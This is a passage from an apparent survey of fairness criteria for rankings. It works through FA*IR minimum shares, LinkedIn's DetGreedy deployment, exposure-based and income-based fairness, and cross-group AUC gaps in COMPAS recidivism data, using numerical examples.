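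| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By score | M95 | M93 | M91 | M89 | M87 | M85 | W84 | M83 | M81 | M79 |
| Women required | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| FA\*IR | M95 | M93 | M91 | W84 | M89 | M87 | W78 | M85 | W74 | M83 |

Two women who scored 78 and 74 replace two men who scored 81 and 79. The total score falls by less than 1%, from 867 to 859, but the man with 81 loses his place while a woman with 74 gets one. Zehlike and colleagues measure the loss by the largest gap of this kind, here 7 points, because it can be traced to a particular person. They proved that FA\*IR makes this gap as small as possible among rankings that meet the same minimum counts and keep each group in order of score.

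They then compared FA\*IR with sorting by score on several datasets. The ranking quality in this table gives more weight to higher positions, and sorting by score would get 1. The last column shows how many positions the person with the strongest complaint lost, meaning the person ranked furthest in score below where they should be:

| List | Protected group (share of dataset) | Share of list by score | Target | Share with FA\*IR | Ranking quality | Positions lost |
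|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 defendants with the lowest COMPAS risk | Black defendants (51%) | 25% | 50% | 46% | 0.986 | 319 |
| 100 most creditworthy applicants in a German dataset | Under 35 (55%) | 24% | 60% | 50% | 0.991 | 30 |
| 1,500 best SAT scores | Women (53%) | 49% | 60% | 57% | 0.9996 | 365 |

A minimum-share rule can move one person down hundreds of places while barely changing the average quality of the list. An organisation that adopts such a rule should check both the average quality and how far individuals drop, because a person who drops that far is the one likely to complain.

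The protected group's share stays below the target in all three lists because the test allows for bad luck. This is reasonable for one list, but the shortfalls add up over many. Suppose an employer runs 100 searches with a target of 50% and gets exactly three women in each top 10. Every list passes the uncorrected test, yet women hold only 300 of the 1,000 places, which chance could not plausibly explain. FA\*IR produces this pattern whenever men score much higher than women, since it promotes a woman only when the table requires one. Anyone who uses the test repeatedly should also test the lists together.

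### Several protected groups

Running FA\*IR separately for each group does not work well. If the target is 30% for each of two groups, the first candidate from each must appear by position 7, and the method does not specify which group gets that position. If the two are treated as one group with a target of 60%, the higher-scoring group can take all the protected places.

*Fair Top-k Ranking with multiple protected groups* (Zehlike, Sühr and colleagues, 2022) replaces the coin with a weighted die that has one side for each group. Several combinations of counts can then pass at the same position, so there is no single table of minimum counts. If two protected groups each have a target of one third, the top 4 passes the uncorrected test with two people from either group or one from each. Choosing one combination limits which ones can follow at later positions, so the acceptable counts form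 a tree. The algorithm follows the most likely branch under the die's probabilities, which at position 4 is one person from each protected group.

No known formula gives the correction in this case, so Zehlike and colleagues roll the die to create 10,000 fair rankings, count how many fail, and adjust the level until about 10% fail. Building the tree for 100 positions and six protected groups takes several weeks, but users can then store and share it.

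When Zehlike and colleagues merged defendants aged 25–45 with those under 25 in the COMPAS data, no one under 25 reached the top 500. When they set a separate target for each group that matched its share of the data, defendants under 25 did appear, but ranking quality fell by 3.5%, compared with 0.1% when the groups were merged.

How much minimum shares reduce ranking quality depends heavily on the targets. In another test, the protected groups were young women of colour, young white women and young men of colour, who together made up 17% of the data. Setting each group's target equal to its share of the data reduced ranking quality by 1.8%. Raising the targets to 25% for each group, or 75% in total, reduced it by 18%.

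Zehlike and colleagues choose the most likely branch rather than the one with the highest scores, because bias may lower some groups' scores more than others', which would make scores comparable only within a group. But when no minimum applies at a position, their algorithm still compares scores across groups and picks the highest-scoring candidate.

### Upper and lower bounds, and why overlap is hard

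A user can also set the counts directly. In the system of Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi (2017), in *Ranking with Fairness Constraints*, the user sets a lower limit $L_{k\ell}$ and an upper limit $U_{k\ell}$ on how many items with property $\ell$ may appear in the top $k$:

$$L_{k\ell}\;\le\;\text{number of items with property } \ell \text{ in the top } k\;\le\;U_{k\ell}$$

The aim is then to find the ranking with the highest total value within these limits. FA\*IR's table is one way to choose the lower limits.

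If each item has only one property, such as an age band, an algorithm can find the best ranking quickly. With upper limits alone, the algorithm only needs to fill each position with the most valuable item that breaks no limit.

This simple method can fail when properties overlap. Suppose the top 2 may contain at most one woman and at most one person under 30. The candidates, from highest to lowest score, are a woman of 25, a woman of 40 and a man of 25. Choosing the woman of 25 first uses up both allowances, so neither of the others can take second place. The only acceptable pair is the woman of 40 and the man of 25. With many properties, every choice can block others further down the ranking.

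Celis and colleagues proved that when items can have three or more properties, even deciding whether an acceptable ranking exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. People have at least three such properties, including gender, ethnicity and age. Finding an exact solution is still practical when there are few distinct combinations of properties.

For larger problems with only upper limits and plenty of eligible items, Celis and colleagues offer a fast approximation. When items have up to three properties, it guarantees a fifth of the best possible value but may exceed the limits by a factor of two, so a top 10 capped at three men could include six. This guarantee is weak, though they expect the method to do much better in practice. They had web pages and images in mind, and warn that ranking people may need more care because two people of equal value can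 have different chances of a high position.

Limits on counts can also apply when combining several rankings, such as those of different committee members. *Fairness in Aggregation* (2026) gives an efficient algorithm that finds the fair top $k$ closest to these rankings.

### The LinkedIn deployment

In 2018, LinkedIn tested minimum shares in the search tool that recruiters use to find candidates. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes the system and calls it the first large-scale deployment of its kind in hiring.

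The target for each search was the gender mix of the people who met the recruiter's criteria. If 48,000 women and 32,000 men matched, the target was 60% women and 40% men. LinkedIn then reordered the results with an algorithm called DetGreedy. For a group with target share $p$, DetGreedy is designed to place at least $\lfloor pk \rfloor$ people ($pk$ rounded down) and at most $\lceil pk \rceil$ ($pk$ rounded up) in the top $k$. If a group is below its minimum, the algorithm next picks that group's highest-scoring remaining candidate. Otherwise, it picks the highest-scoring remaining candidate from any group below its maximum.

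DetGreedy makes no allowance for chance, so it is stricter than FA\*IR. In the example with ten positions and a target of 50%, it would put a woman in every second position, five in all. With up to three groups, DetGreedy always meets the minimums if there are enough candidates, but with four or more it can fail. In simulations with up to ten groups, a slower method called DetConstSort always met the minimums but reduced ranking quality more than DetGreedy did. LinkedIn chose DetGreedy because it was simple and the test concerned only gender.

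The test lasted three weeks and involved hundreds of thousands of recruiters. A random half of them saw the reordered results:

| | Sorted by score | Reordered |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that met the minimum for every gender at every prefix | 33% | 95% |
| Average skew of the most under-represented gender in the top 100 | −0.259 | −0.011 |
| Messages sent to candidates, and messages accepted | baseline | within 1%, not statistically significant |

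Skew is the logarithm of a group's share divided by its target, so 0 means the group has exactly its target share. After the test, LinkedIn extended the system to all users of the tool worldwide.

This is strong evidence that a company can make its lists representative without recruiters using the tool less, but weaker evidence that women's prospects improved, because the published results do not break down messages by the candidate's gender or cover hiring. Zehlike and colleagues cite a 2020 study of online hiring by Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju, which suggests that guaranteed minimum shares raise the selection rates of under-represented groups but do not fully offset employers' prejudices. For instance, employers who prefer men for help with moving house may still pass over women at the top of the list.

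### Merit, order and the choice of target

A table of minimum counts does not account for whether the groups differ in merit. The FA\*IR paper accepts this and expects the user to know already that the scores treat the protected group unfairly, since the algorithm cannot detect this. If the user is wrong, the minimums move less suitable people up the list.

LinkedIn's choice of target partly answers this objection. If everyone who matches a search counts as qualified ($Y = 1$), matching each gender's share of the top places to its share of the matching candidates amounts to equal opportunity, because qualified women and men reach the top of the list at equal rates. But this depends on how well the search criteria identify qualified candidates. If a recruiter asks for ten years of unbroken employment and this rules out capable women, the target for women falls because fewer of them match.

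Minimum counts also leave much of the order unspecified. With $p = 0.5$, a top 10 with women in positions 4, 7 and 9 passes, and so does one with women in positions 1, 2 and 3, although the women in the second ranking will get far more attention. Exposure criteria measure that attention directly.

Whether a ranking passes can depend on the target. Zehlike and colleagues found that the top 10 results for "economist" on XING, a German job platform, included one woman, in first place. Under the uncorrected test, this list passes with a target of 30% but fails with a target of 40%, because the higher target requires a second woman by position 9.

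The FA\*IR paper suggests taking targets from laws or public commitments, such as the goal that people with disabilities make up 12% of workers in US federal agencies. But at $p = 0.12$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the first disabled candidate need not appear until position 19. An agency that interviews ten people could meet the criterion every time without interviewing anyone with a disability. For small groups, a direct rule such as "at least one in the top 10" is more useful than a statistical test.

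Defenders of minimum shares can reply that scores near a cut-off are often too noisy to justify a strict order, so changing it loses little. How far this is true depends on the gap between the scores. Suppose each score in the ten-person example has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 points, and nothing else is known about the candidates. There is then a 0.56 probability that the man with 79, who loses his place, is better than the woman with 78, who gains one. For the man with 81 and the woman with 74, the probability is 0.84. The first exchange is therefore much easier to justify by noise than the second, and the noise would have to be very large to justify a drop of 319 places.

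Noise alone also gives no reason to favour one group, because a random error is as likely to raise a woman's score as a man's. So the case for a minimum share still depends on one of the earlier claims, about biased measurement or justice.

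## Sharing attention between groups across a ranking

Unlike minimum counts, exposure criteria take full account of the order of a list. They weight each position by the attention it receives, then compare how much attention each group gets.

### Position weights and exposure

The weight of position $j$, written $v_j$, estimates the share of users who look at that position. A common choice is

$$v_j=\frac{1}{\log_2(1+j)}$$

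which comes from discounted cumulative gain, a standard measure of ranking quality.

A person's exposure in a single list is the weight of their position. In a randomised ranking, it is the expected weight:

$$\text{Exposure}(i)=\sum_{j}P_{ij}\,v_j$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the probability that person $i$ appears in position $j$. A group's exposure is the average exposure of its members. *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank* (2026) still uses this definition of a person's exposure.

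Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, give the example of a website that shows employers six applicants for a software job. A score of 0.77 means that 77% of employers would find the applicant suitable. Sorting by score puts the three men (M) above the three women (W):

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1.000 | 0.631 | 0.500 | 0.431 | 0.387 | 0.356 |
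| Applicant and score | M 0.80 | M 0.79 | M 0.78 | W 0.77 | W 0.76 | W 0.75 |

With these weights, the men's average exposure is 0.710 and the women's is 0.391, which is 45% less (Singh and Joachims put the gap at 30%). The women's average score is only 4% lower, but sorting produces a much larger gap in exposure because even a tiny difference in score moves someone a whole position.

### Finding the best fair ranking

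No single order of the six applicants gives women and men equal exposure. The closest puts a man first, then the three women, then the other two men, and it still gives women 10% less exposure than men. A randomised ranking can close the gap, but checking every order to find the best randomised ranking is infeasible, because 20 candidates can be ordered in more than two quintillion ways. Singh and Joachims instead work with the placement probabilities $P_{ij}$, which number only 400 for 20 candidates.

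Their method first finds the probabilities that give users the most value. With $s_i$ for the score of person $i$, it solves:

$$\max_{P}\ \sum_{i}\sum_{j}s_i\,P_{ij}\,v_j$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i P_{ij}=1,\quad \sum_j P_{ij}=1,\quad P_{ij}\ge 0,\quad \sum_i\sum_j f_i\,P_{ij}\,g_j=h$$

The objective is the ranking's expected utility, which weights each person's score by their exposure. The first two conditions ensure that every position has one occupant and every person has one position. The last condition is the fairness constraint, and the user chooses $f$, $g$ and $h$ to suit the criterion. For example, to equalise exposure between three men and three women, the user sets $f_i$ to 1/3 for each man and −1/3 for each woman, uses the position weights as $g$, and sets $h$ to 0.

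This is a linear program, meaning that the objective and all the conditions are weighted sums of the unknowns, so standard software can solve it efficiently. Without the fairness condition, the solution is simply to sort by score. With equal exposure, one best solution for the six applicants is:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| W 0.77 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
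| M 0.79 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| W 0.76 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| M 0.78 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| W 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A website has to display a list, so the next step converts the table of probabilities into lists. By a theorem of Birkhoff and von Neumann, any table of probabilities whose rows and columns all sum to 1 is a weighted average of complete orders. To find these orders, one can pick an order that uses only nonzero entries, give it a weight equal to the smallest of those entries, subtract that weight from each of them, and repeat until every entry in the table is zero. Here one can start with man, woman, man, woman, man, woman at a weight of 0.5, which leaves the reverse pattern, starting with a woman, also at 0.5. For $N$ candidates, $(N-1)^2+1$ orders are always enough, which is 26 for six candidates and 9,802 for 100.

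Finally, the website draws one of these orders at random, using the weights as probabilities. Singh and Joachims suggest tying the draw to the user's identity so that someone who repeats a search sees the same list.

Men and women now both have an average exposure of 0.551. Expected utility falls by about 0.4%, from 2.581 to 2.570, so the price of fairness is 1.004.

### Three ways to share exposure

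Singh and Joachims write three criteria in this form. For groups $A$ and $B$ with average scores $\bar s_A$ and $\bar s_B$, they are:

- Demographic parity of exposure: $\text{Exposure}(A)=\text{Exposure}(B)$.
- Exposure proportional to merit: $\text{Exposure}(A)/\bar s_A=\text{Exposure}(B)/\bar s_B$.
- Clicks proportional to merit: $\text{Clicks}(A)/\bar s_A=\text{Clicks}(B)/\bar s_B$.

The last criterion assumes that a user clicks on someone if they look at that person and find them suitable. A group's average number of expected clicks is then

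$$\text{Clicks}(G)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i\in G}s_i\cdot\text{Exposure}(i)$$

With more than two groups, one can require each group's average exposure to equal the average for everyone, as *Learning Fair Ranking Policies via Differentiable Optimization of Ordered Weighted Averages* (2024) does.

Clicks proportional to merit is closer to equal opportunity than to exposure proportional to merit, despite the similar name. Dividing a group's clicks by its average score gives its average exposure, weighted toward members with higher scores. If every score were 1 or 0, this would be the average exposure of people with $Y = 1$. Exposure proportional to merit instead lets a group's exposure fall with its base rate.

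The costs of the three criteria depend mainly on how much the groups' scores differ. Singh and Joachims also consider men with scores of 0.82, 0.81 and 0.80 and women with 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. The losses below are relative to sorting by score:

| Criterion | Lists that start with a man, similar scores | Utility lost, similar scores | Utility lost, women's scores near zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity of exposure | 50% | 0.43% | 21% |
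| Exposure proportional to merit | 57% | 0.40% | impossible to meet |
| Clicks proportional to merit | 50% | 0.43% | 16% |

Demographic parity of exposure ignores the scores, so the same half-and-half lottery satisfies it in both cases. When the women's scores are near zero, half of employers' attention goes to applicants whom almost no employer wants, and the price of fairness rises to 1.27. Singh and Joachims note that if one group contains everyone who is relevant and the other keeps growing, utility under equal exposure approaches zero.

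Exposure proportional to merit fails for a different reason, which is that the women get more than their proportional share in any order. The men's average score is about 40 times the women's, but even a list with all the men on top gives men only 1.8 times as much exposure. Singh and Joachims suggest widening the range of possible ratios by adding candidates from neither group, or from the group with more merit. The website can meet the click criterion with less loss of ranking quality than demographic parity by promoting mainly the woman with a score of 0.03, who accounts for half of the women's total.

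Utility losses followed the same order on real data. Singh and Joachims ranked 25 news articles from two sources, using readers' ratings as scores. Sorting by score already made exposure nearly proportional to merit, so enforcing that proportion hardly changed utility. Demographic parity reduced utility the most, and moved the lower-rated source's first article from position 5 to position 1 or 2.

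The best criterion also depends on what readers use the list for. When people search for images of chief executives, they may take the results as a sample of who holds that job. Exposure proportional to relevance would give them a more accurate picture than either sorting or equal exposure. When applicants have nearly equal merit, demographic parity is simpler to explain and reduces the ranking's quality only slightly more. The argument for it is weaker if the scores differ greatly and the decision-maker trusts them. According to Zehlike and colleagues, most merit-based exposure criteria use the score without correcting it, so any bias in the score also affects the exposure each group receives.

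### Why proportional to merit?

Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Fair Ranking as Fair Division*, object that nobody has justified making exposure proportional to merit rather than, say, merit squared. The choice is hard to defend partly because many merit scores have no natural zero.

For instance, software often rescales scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. In the example with similar scores, this changes the men's average from 0.79 to 0.8 and the women's from 0.76 to 0.2. Men would now be entitled to four times as much exposure as women, which is more than any ranking can give them, so an auditor would conclude that sorting by score is unfair to men. *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings* (Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues, 2022) lists this sensitivity to rescaling among the weaknesses of such measures. Exposure proportional to merit is meaningful only if a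 score of 0 really means no merit and a score twice as high means twice the merit.

Even with meaningful scores, proportional exposure can leave someone worse off than a random order would. Saito and Joachims show this with two items and two users, who could be two candidates, Ana and Ben, and two employers. Each employer looks only at the candidate in first place. The first employer finds Ana suitable with probability 0.8 and Ben with probability 0.3, and the second with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4. Their total merits are therefore 1.3 and 0.7. The benefit in this table is the expected number of employers who look at the candidate and find them suitable:

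| Ranking | Ana's exposure | Ben's exposure | Ana's benefit | Ben's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted by score | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.30 | 0.00 |
| Best ranking with exposure proportional to merit | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| Random order | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Largest product of benefits | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The best ranking under the proportional criterion always shows Ana to the first employer and shows Ben to the second 70% of the time. Ben gets exactly his share of exposure but benefits less than he would if the website shuffled the candidates.

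Saito and Joachims instead propose that nobody should prefer another person's positions to their own, and that nobody should do worse than under a random order. To pursue both conditions, they choose the ranking with the largest product of everyone's benefits, because a product is small whenever one person gets almost nothing. In the example, this method shows Ana to the first employer and Ben to the second, which is better for both of them than a random order. The conditions protect individuals but do not directly limit the gap between groups.

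### Fair only on average

The linear program guarantees equal exposure over many draws, but not within the single list an employer sees in one search. In the six-applicant lottery, every list gives one gender 25% less exposure than the other.

Choosing different lists can reduce this problem without changing average exposure or utility, which depend only on the probabilities. The table of probabilities above also decomposes into the list man, woman, woman, man, woman, man and the same list with men and women swapped. This reduces the gap within each list from 25% to 15%. Anyone using the method should therefore compare several decompositions rather than accept the first one the software finds.

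*Sampling Ex-Post Group-Fair Rankings* (2022) presents stricter algorithms, which sample at random only from rankings that keep each group's number of candidates in the top $k$ between a lower and an upper limit. Every employer therefore sees a list that meets the limits, but who comes first still varies at random. The method can work without scores if the candidates within each group are already ranked.

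Zehlike and colleagues also point out that an exposure criterion, unlike tests of every prefix, lets lower positions make up for higher ones. If a ranking of four men and four women puts a man first, the women in positions 2–5 and the other men last, the men's average exposure is 0.501 and the women's is 0.487, a gap of only 3%. Yet a recruiter who phones only the first applicant will always phone a man. Where the top position matters most, an exposure criterion needs a separate rule for who gets it.

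Group averages can also hide differences between individuals. In the half-and-half lottery, the man with a score of 0.80 has an average exposure of 0.815, while the man with 0.78 has only 0.372. The lottery removes the gap between men and women but leaves one almost as large among the men. *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (2020) warns that its own measure has a similar problem, since it can give the same value whether the shortfall in exposure is concentrated on a few items or spread over many.

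Singh and Joachims note that their method can treat each person as a group of one. Exposure can then be proportional to merit if the scores are close enough. Making clicks proportional to merit requires giving everyone the same exposure, because dividing a person's clicks by their own score leaves only their exposure. A website would then have to shuffle the candidates and ignore merit.

### How much the weights matter

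The position weights are an assumption about how people read, and the measured gap depends heavily on them. For the six applicants sorted by score:

| Assumption about attention | Women's exposure compared with men's |
|---|---|
| Falls logarithmically, as above | 45% less |
| Halves with each position | 88% less |
| Users see only the first three | 100% less |

The half-and-half lottery equalises exposure under all three assumptions, because each gender occupies every position half the time. In general, exposure is equal under any weights if each group's chance of holding each position matches its share of the candidates. Someone who does not trust the weights can require this directly, although it is stricter than equal exposure and may reduce utility more. The lottery needed to make exposure proportional to merit does depend on the weights. If attention halves with each position, 53% of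 lists have to start with a man, rather than 57%.

A website can estimate its own weights by changing the order of results and recording how users respond. Patro, Porcaro and colleagues (2022), in *Fair ranking*, warn that these estimates are very uncertain because attention also depends on the page layout, images, text size and summaries, which websites often change automatically. For example, a photograph may draw users to the fifth result before the second. Some searches may also show a combination of results whose exposure nobody can estimate, and *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) proposes showing such rankings less often.

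The simpler assumption that attention depends only on position remains common. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) describes several formulas for attention, all based on it, and *Equity vs. Equality* (2026) uses it in its model of shoppers.

Many search systems first retrieve a limited set of candidates and then rank them. People left out of that set get no exposure, whatever the weights. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026) cites evidence that exposure depends more on getting into the set than on position within it, and that reordering alone is unlikely to correct a biased first stage. In the six-applicant example, equal exposure does not help qualified women whom the first search missed.

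Comparing exposure gaps between lists of different lengths is also misleading. With equal groups and logarithmic weights, the largest possible difference in average exposure is 0.32 in a list of six but only about 0.10 in a list of 100. A gap of 0.10 is therefore moderate in the short list but about the largest possible in the long one. Schumacher and colleagues tested the main exposure measures and found that none was comparable across list lengths or group proportions.

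Averaging exposure ratios over several lists can also show an advantage that doesn't exist. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a man or a woman comes first in a list of two. The ratio of the woman's exposure to the man's is either 0.63 or 1.58, so the average ratio is 1.11, which wrongly suggests that women have an advantage. An auditor should average each group's exposure over all the lists before taking the ratio.

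### Exposure, opportunity and income

Exposure matters to people mainly because it can lead to a job, a sale or a match, and it may do so more often for one group than another. *Fair ranking* gives an example in which two employers each see three workers, with position weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The first employer sees one red worker followed by two blue ones, and the second sees one blue worker followed by two red ones. Each group's exposure totals 1. But the second employer ignores blue workers and treats the two red ones as if they were first and second, so red workers get 1.5 units of real attention in total and blue workers get 0.4.

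Evidence from hiring suggests that exposure can be misleading in either direction. *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju, 2020) reports an experiment in which 1,079 people acted as employers. For each of three tasks (shopping, event staffing and help with moving), they chose four workers from a list of ten based on data from the website TaskRabbit. Each original list had seven men and three women, with most of the women near the bottom.

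Moving women up the ranking helped them but did not fully offset employers' prejudices. It helped more when the women's profiles resembled the men's. Some participants picked people from the bottom to give inexperienced workers a chance. The experiment tested DetGreedy, not the linear program, so it does not show whether equal exposure leads to equal hiring.

Recruiters at the job site Jobindex, by contrast, narrowed the gap themselves. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) examined their searches for candidates without automated recommendations. Women were under-represented among the candidates they contacted, but less so than among those they merely viewed or clicked on. Measuring views alone would therefore have overstated the gap in contacts.

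The value of exposure also changes over time, so rotating positions is fair only if the turns are worth about the same. In another example from *Fair ranking*, two news agencies publish equally good articles about the same event. The first agency's article is on top for the first hour and the second agency's for the next. The top position has a weight of 0.6 and the other 0.4, so each article has a total exposure of 1. But if interest in the story halves after the first hour, the first agency gets 0.8 units of attention and the second gets 0.7.

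Patro and colleagues add that attention can spill over from one item to another. In their example, a shop recommends five products equally often, but each product page also suggests two similar products. If a fifth of visitors follow these suggestions, the products' shares of exposure range from 16% to 24%. Sellers can also exploit a rule that gives every product equal exposure. If two sellers have two products each, a seller who lists a disguised copy of one product raises their share from 50% to 60%. Counting exposure by seller instead of by product would remove this incentive, as long as the seller cannot open a second account.

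### Making income the target

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Exposure*, propose to equalise what exposure produces. They use "income" for any measurable benefit to the person or company in the ranking, such as sales or orders. An item's income is its exposure multiplied by the income that each unit of exposure brings at that time, added up over many rankings. A set of rankings is fair if income is proportional to relevance. For $m$ items with income $I$ and relevance $R$, the measure of unfairness is

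$$\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{x\neq y}\left(I_xR_y-I_yR_x\right)^2$$

which is zero when every item has the same ratio of income to relevance.

The DIDRF algorithm fills each list from the top. For each position, it scores every remaining item by combining two parts. The first is the item's relevance multiplied by the position weight. The second estimates how much placing the item there would reduce unfairness, given the attention all items have received so far and which items are already on the list. This estimate favours items that have received too little attention for their relevance, but less strongly if the position would give them too much. The item with the highest score gets the position, and a setting controls how much fairness counts.

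Li and colleagues tested DIDRF on two public collections of search queries, MQ2008 and MSLR-WEB30K. These contain relevance ratings but no income, so the researchers assigned each document a pattern of income over time from real logs, either of advertising campaigns or of sales in an online shop. Each test ran for 10,000 rankings, in which users saw only the top five results. This table shows the results when the system knew each document's relevance, with ranking quality as a percentage of the quality of sorting by relevance. Lower unfairness is better, but the two collections use different scales:

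| | MQ2008, advertising: quality | MQ2008, advertising: unfairness | MSLR-WEB30K, shop: quality | MSLR-WEB30K, shop: unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted by relevance | 100 | 24.18 | 100 | 3.04 |
| Random order | 53 | 25.10 | 40 | 1.73 |
| Existing method with the lowest unfairness | 86 | 1.34 | 69 | 1.07 |
| DIDRF | 88 | 1.21 | 89 | 1.01 |

DIDRF had the lowest unfairness in both tests and better ranking quality than the other fairness methods. Compared with the best existing method, it was slightly fairer but had much better quality on MSLR-WEB30K. When the system had to learn relevance from clicks on that collection, DIDRF still did better than the other fairness methods. But its quality fell to 45% of the maximum, compared with 51% for sorting by estimated relevance and 39% for a random order.

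Li and colleagues adapted all the existing fairness methods to aim for fair income. The comparison therefore shows that DIDRF works well for this aim, but it does not measure how unequal incomes become when a system equalises only exposure. They also assigned income patterns to documents without regard to content, and assumed that the value of a unit of exposure is known. On a real site, the operator would have to estimate that value for each item at each time. The tests compared individual items, so they do not show how well the method would close a gap between groups.

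The idea also applies to groups. Suppose the women in the six-applicant example earn 20% less than the men from the same exposure. To equalise average income, the website would have to give the women 25% more exposure than the men, which it can do by starting 89% of the lists with a woman. Utility falls by only about 0.6% because the applicants' scores are so similar.

Whether the website should do this depends on why women earn less. If employers discriminate, the extra exposure compensates women, but the employers go on discriminating and the men lower on the list bear part of the cost. If the women do less of the work that employers need, the scores are wrong and the website should correct them first. The income figures look the same in both cases, so a website needs other evidence, such as the experiment in which Sühr and colleagues swapped the workers' genders and left the rest of their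 profiles unchanged.

Data from a large dating platform cast doubt on another assumption of such income criteria, that each extra unit of benefit is worth the same to everyone. Kishimoto, Takehi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness*, found that users with few matches were much more likely to leave within a month, and that the first few matches made the most difference. They argue that equal or proportional exposure retains users only by coincidence. Their method instead recommends people according to how much a likely match would raise both sides' chances of staying. In their experiments, this kept more users than methods that maximised matches or fairness. However, retention is the platform's goal and can conflict with what users want, since someone who finds a partner has good reason to leave.

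## Comparing ranking errors between groups

Pairwise criteria compare how often a ranking puts people in the wrong order and which group those errors disadvantage, whereas exposure criteria compare how much attention groups receive. Pairwise criteria extend equal opportunity and equalized odds to rankings without a fixed cut-off.

### Counting misordered pairs

Take one person with $Y = 1$ and one with $Y = 0$. A ranking gets this pair right if the first person comes above the second. The share of such pairs that it gets right is the AUC:

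$$\text{AUC}=P(S_1>S_0)$$

Here $S_1$ is the score of a random person with $Y = 1$, and $S_0$ is the score of a random person with $Y = 0$. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and a random order averages 0.5. *Bipartite Ranking From Multiple Labels* (2025) explains that a tie counts as half a correct pair and that the AUC does not depend on the base rate.

An auditor could calculate the AUC separately for each group, but this can be misleading. Suppose a ranking of six people runs as follows, where + means $Y = 1$ and − means $Y = 0$:

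| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | A+ | A− | B+ | B+ | A+ | B− |

Within group A, the A+ in first place comes above the A−, but the A+ in fifth place does not, so the AUC is 0.5. Within group B, both B+ come above the B−, so the AUC is 1. The ranking therefore seems to treat B better when each group is considered separately. When items from different groups are compared, however, the errors favour A, because both A+ come above the B−, but neither B+ comes above the A−.

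Kallus and Zhou measure this with the cross-group AUC, or xAUC:

$$\text{xAUC}(a,b)=P(S_1^a>S_0^b)$$

xAUC($a$, $b$) is the probability that a random member of $a$ with $Y = 1$ ranks above a random member of $b$ with $Y = 0$. In the example, xAUC(A, B) is 1 and xAUC(B, A) is 0. The difference between the two is the xAUC gap. The overall AUC is a weighted average of the two within-group and the two cross-group values. Here all four have equal weight, so the overall AUC is 0.625, which doesn't show the gap.

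### The recidivism scores

Kallus and Zhou applied the measure to data on 6,167 defendants from ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS. They trained their own model on these data because COMPAS scores take only ten values. In their analysis, $Y = 1$ means that a defendant did not reoffend within two years, so a high score is good for the defendant.

| Probability that the model orders a pair correctly | Black defendants | White defendants |
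|---|---|---|
| Non-reoffender against a reoffender of the same race (AUC) | 0.737 | 0.701 |
| Non-reoffender against a reoffender of the other race (xAUC) | 0.604 | 0.813 |
| Non-reoffender against any reoffender | 0.698 | 0.781 |
| Reoffender against any non-reoffender | 0.766 | 0.641 |

When comparing defendants of the same race, the model is slightly more accurate for Black defendants. When comparing a Black defendant who did not reoffend with a white defendant who did, it rates the Black defendant as riskier in about 40% of pairs. It rates a white defendant who did not reoffend as riskier than a Black defendant who did in only about 19%. The standard errors of the two xAUC values are about 0.02, so chance does not explain the difference. In the last two rows, the racial gap is larger among reoffenders than among non-reoffenders, so much of the disparity comes from white reoffenders whose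 risk the model underestimates.

In the dispute over COMPAS, equivant's *Response to ProPublica* introduces a formal reply that claims "accuracy equity" for the tool, which Kallus and Zhou identify as equal AUC within each race. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* (equivant's earlier name) objected that the company had smoothed its accuracy curves and so concealed differences between Black and white defendants. Even exactly equal AUCs would not have answered the charge of bias, because each AUC compares only defendants of the same race, while an official who sorts everyone into one list routinely compares Black defendants with white ones.

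The analysis does not show that COMPAS itself has a gap of this size, since the scores came from another model. Nor does a gap prove that a model's probabilities are wrong. Suppose two groups of 100 people receive scores of 0.8 or 0.2, and both scores are perfectly calibrated. In group A, 50 people score 0.8, and in group B, 20 do:

| | Y = 1 | Y = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| A, score 0.8 | 40 | 10 |
| A, score 0.2 | 10 | 40 |
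| B, score 0.8 | 16 | 4 |
| B, score 0.2 | 16 | 64 |

The base rates are 50% and 32%. Counting ties as half, xAUC(A, B) is 0.87 and xAUC(B, A) is 0.65. The gap of 0.22 is about as large as the one in the recidivism data, even though the probabilities here contain no error. This is the ranking version of the conflict between calibration and equal error rates.

Kallus and Zhou found their score well calibrated for each race, so at least part of the gap they measured may have the same cause. They acknowledge that when base rates differ, calling the gap unfair assumes that a random non-reoffender of either race should face the same risk of misranking. That is a reasonable goal, but it concerns who should bear the errors, not whether the model is accurate. An auditor who finds a gap should therefore check calibration next. If the scores are miscalibrated, correcting them may help. Otherwise, the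 remaining options are to collect more informative data or to give up some calibration.

### Which pairs to compare

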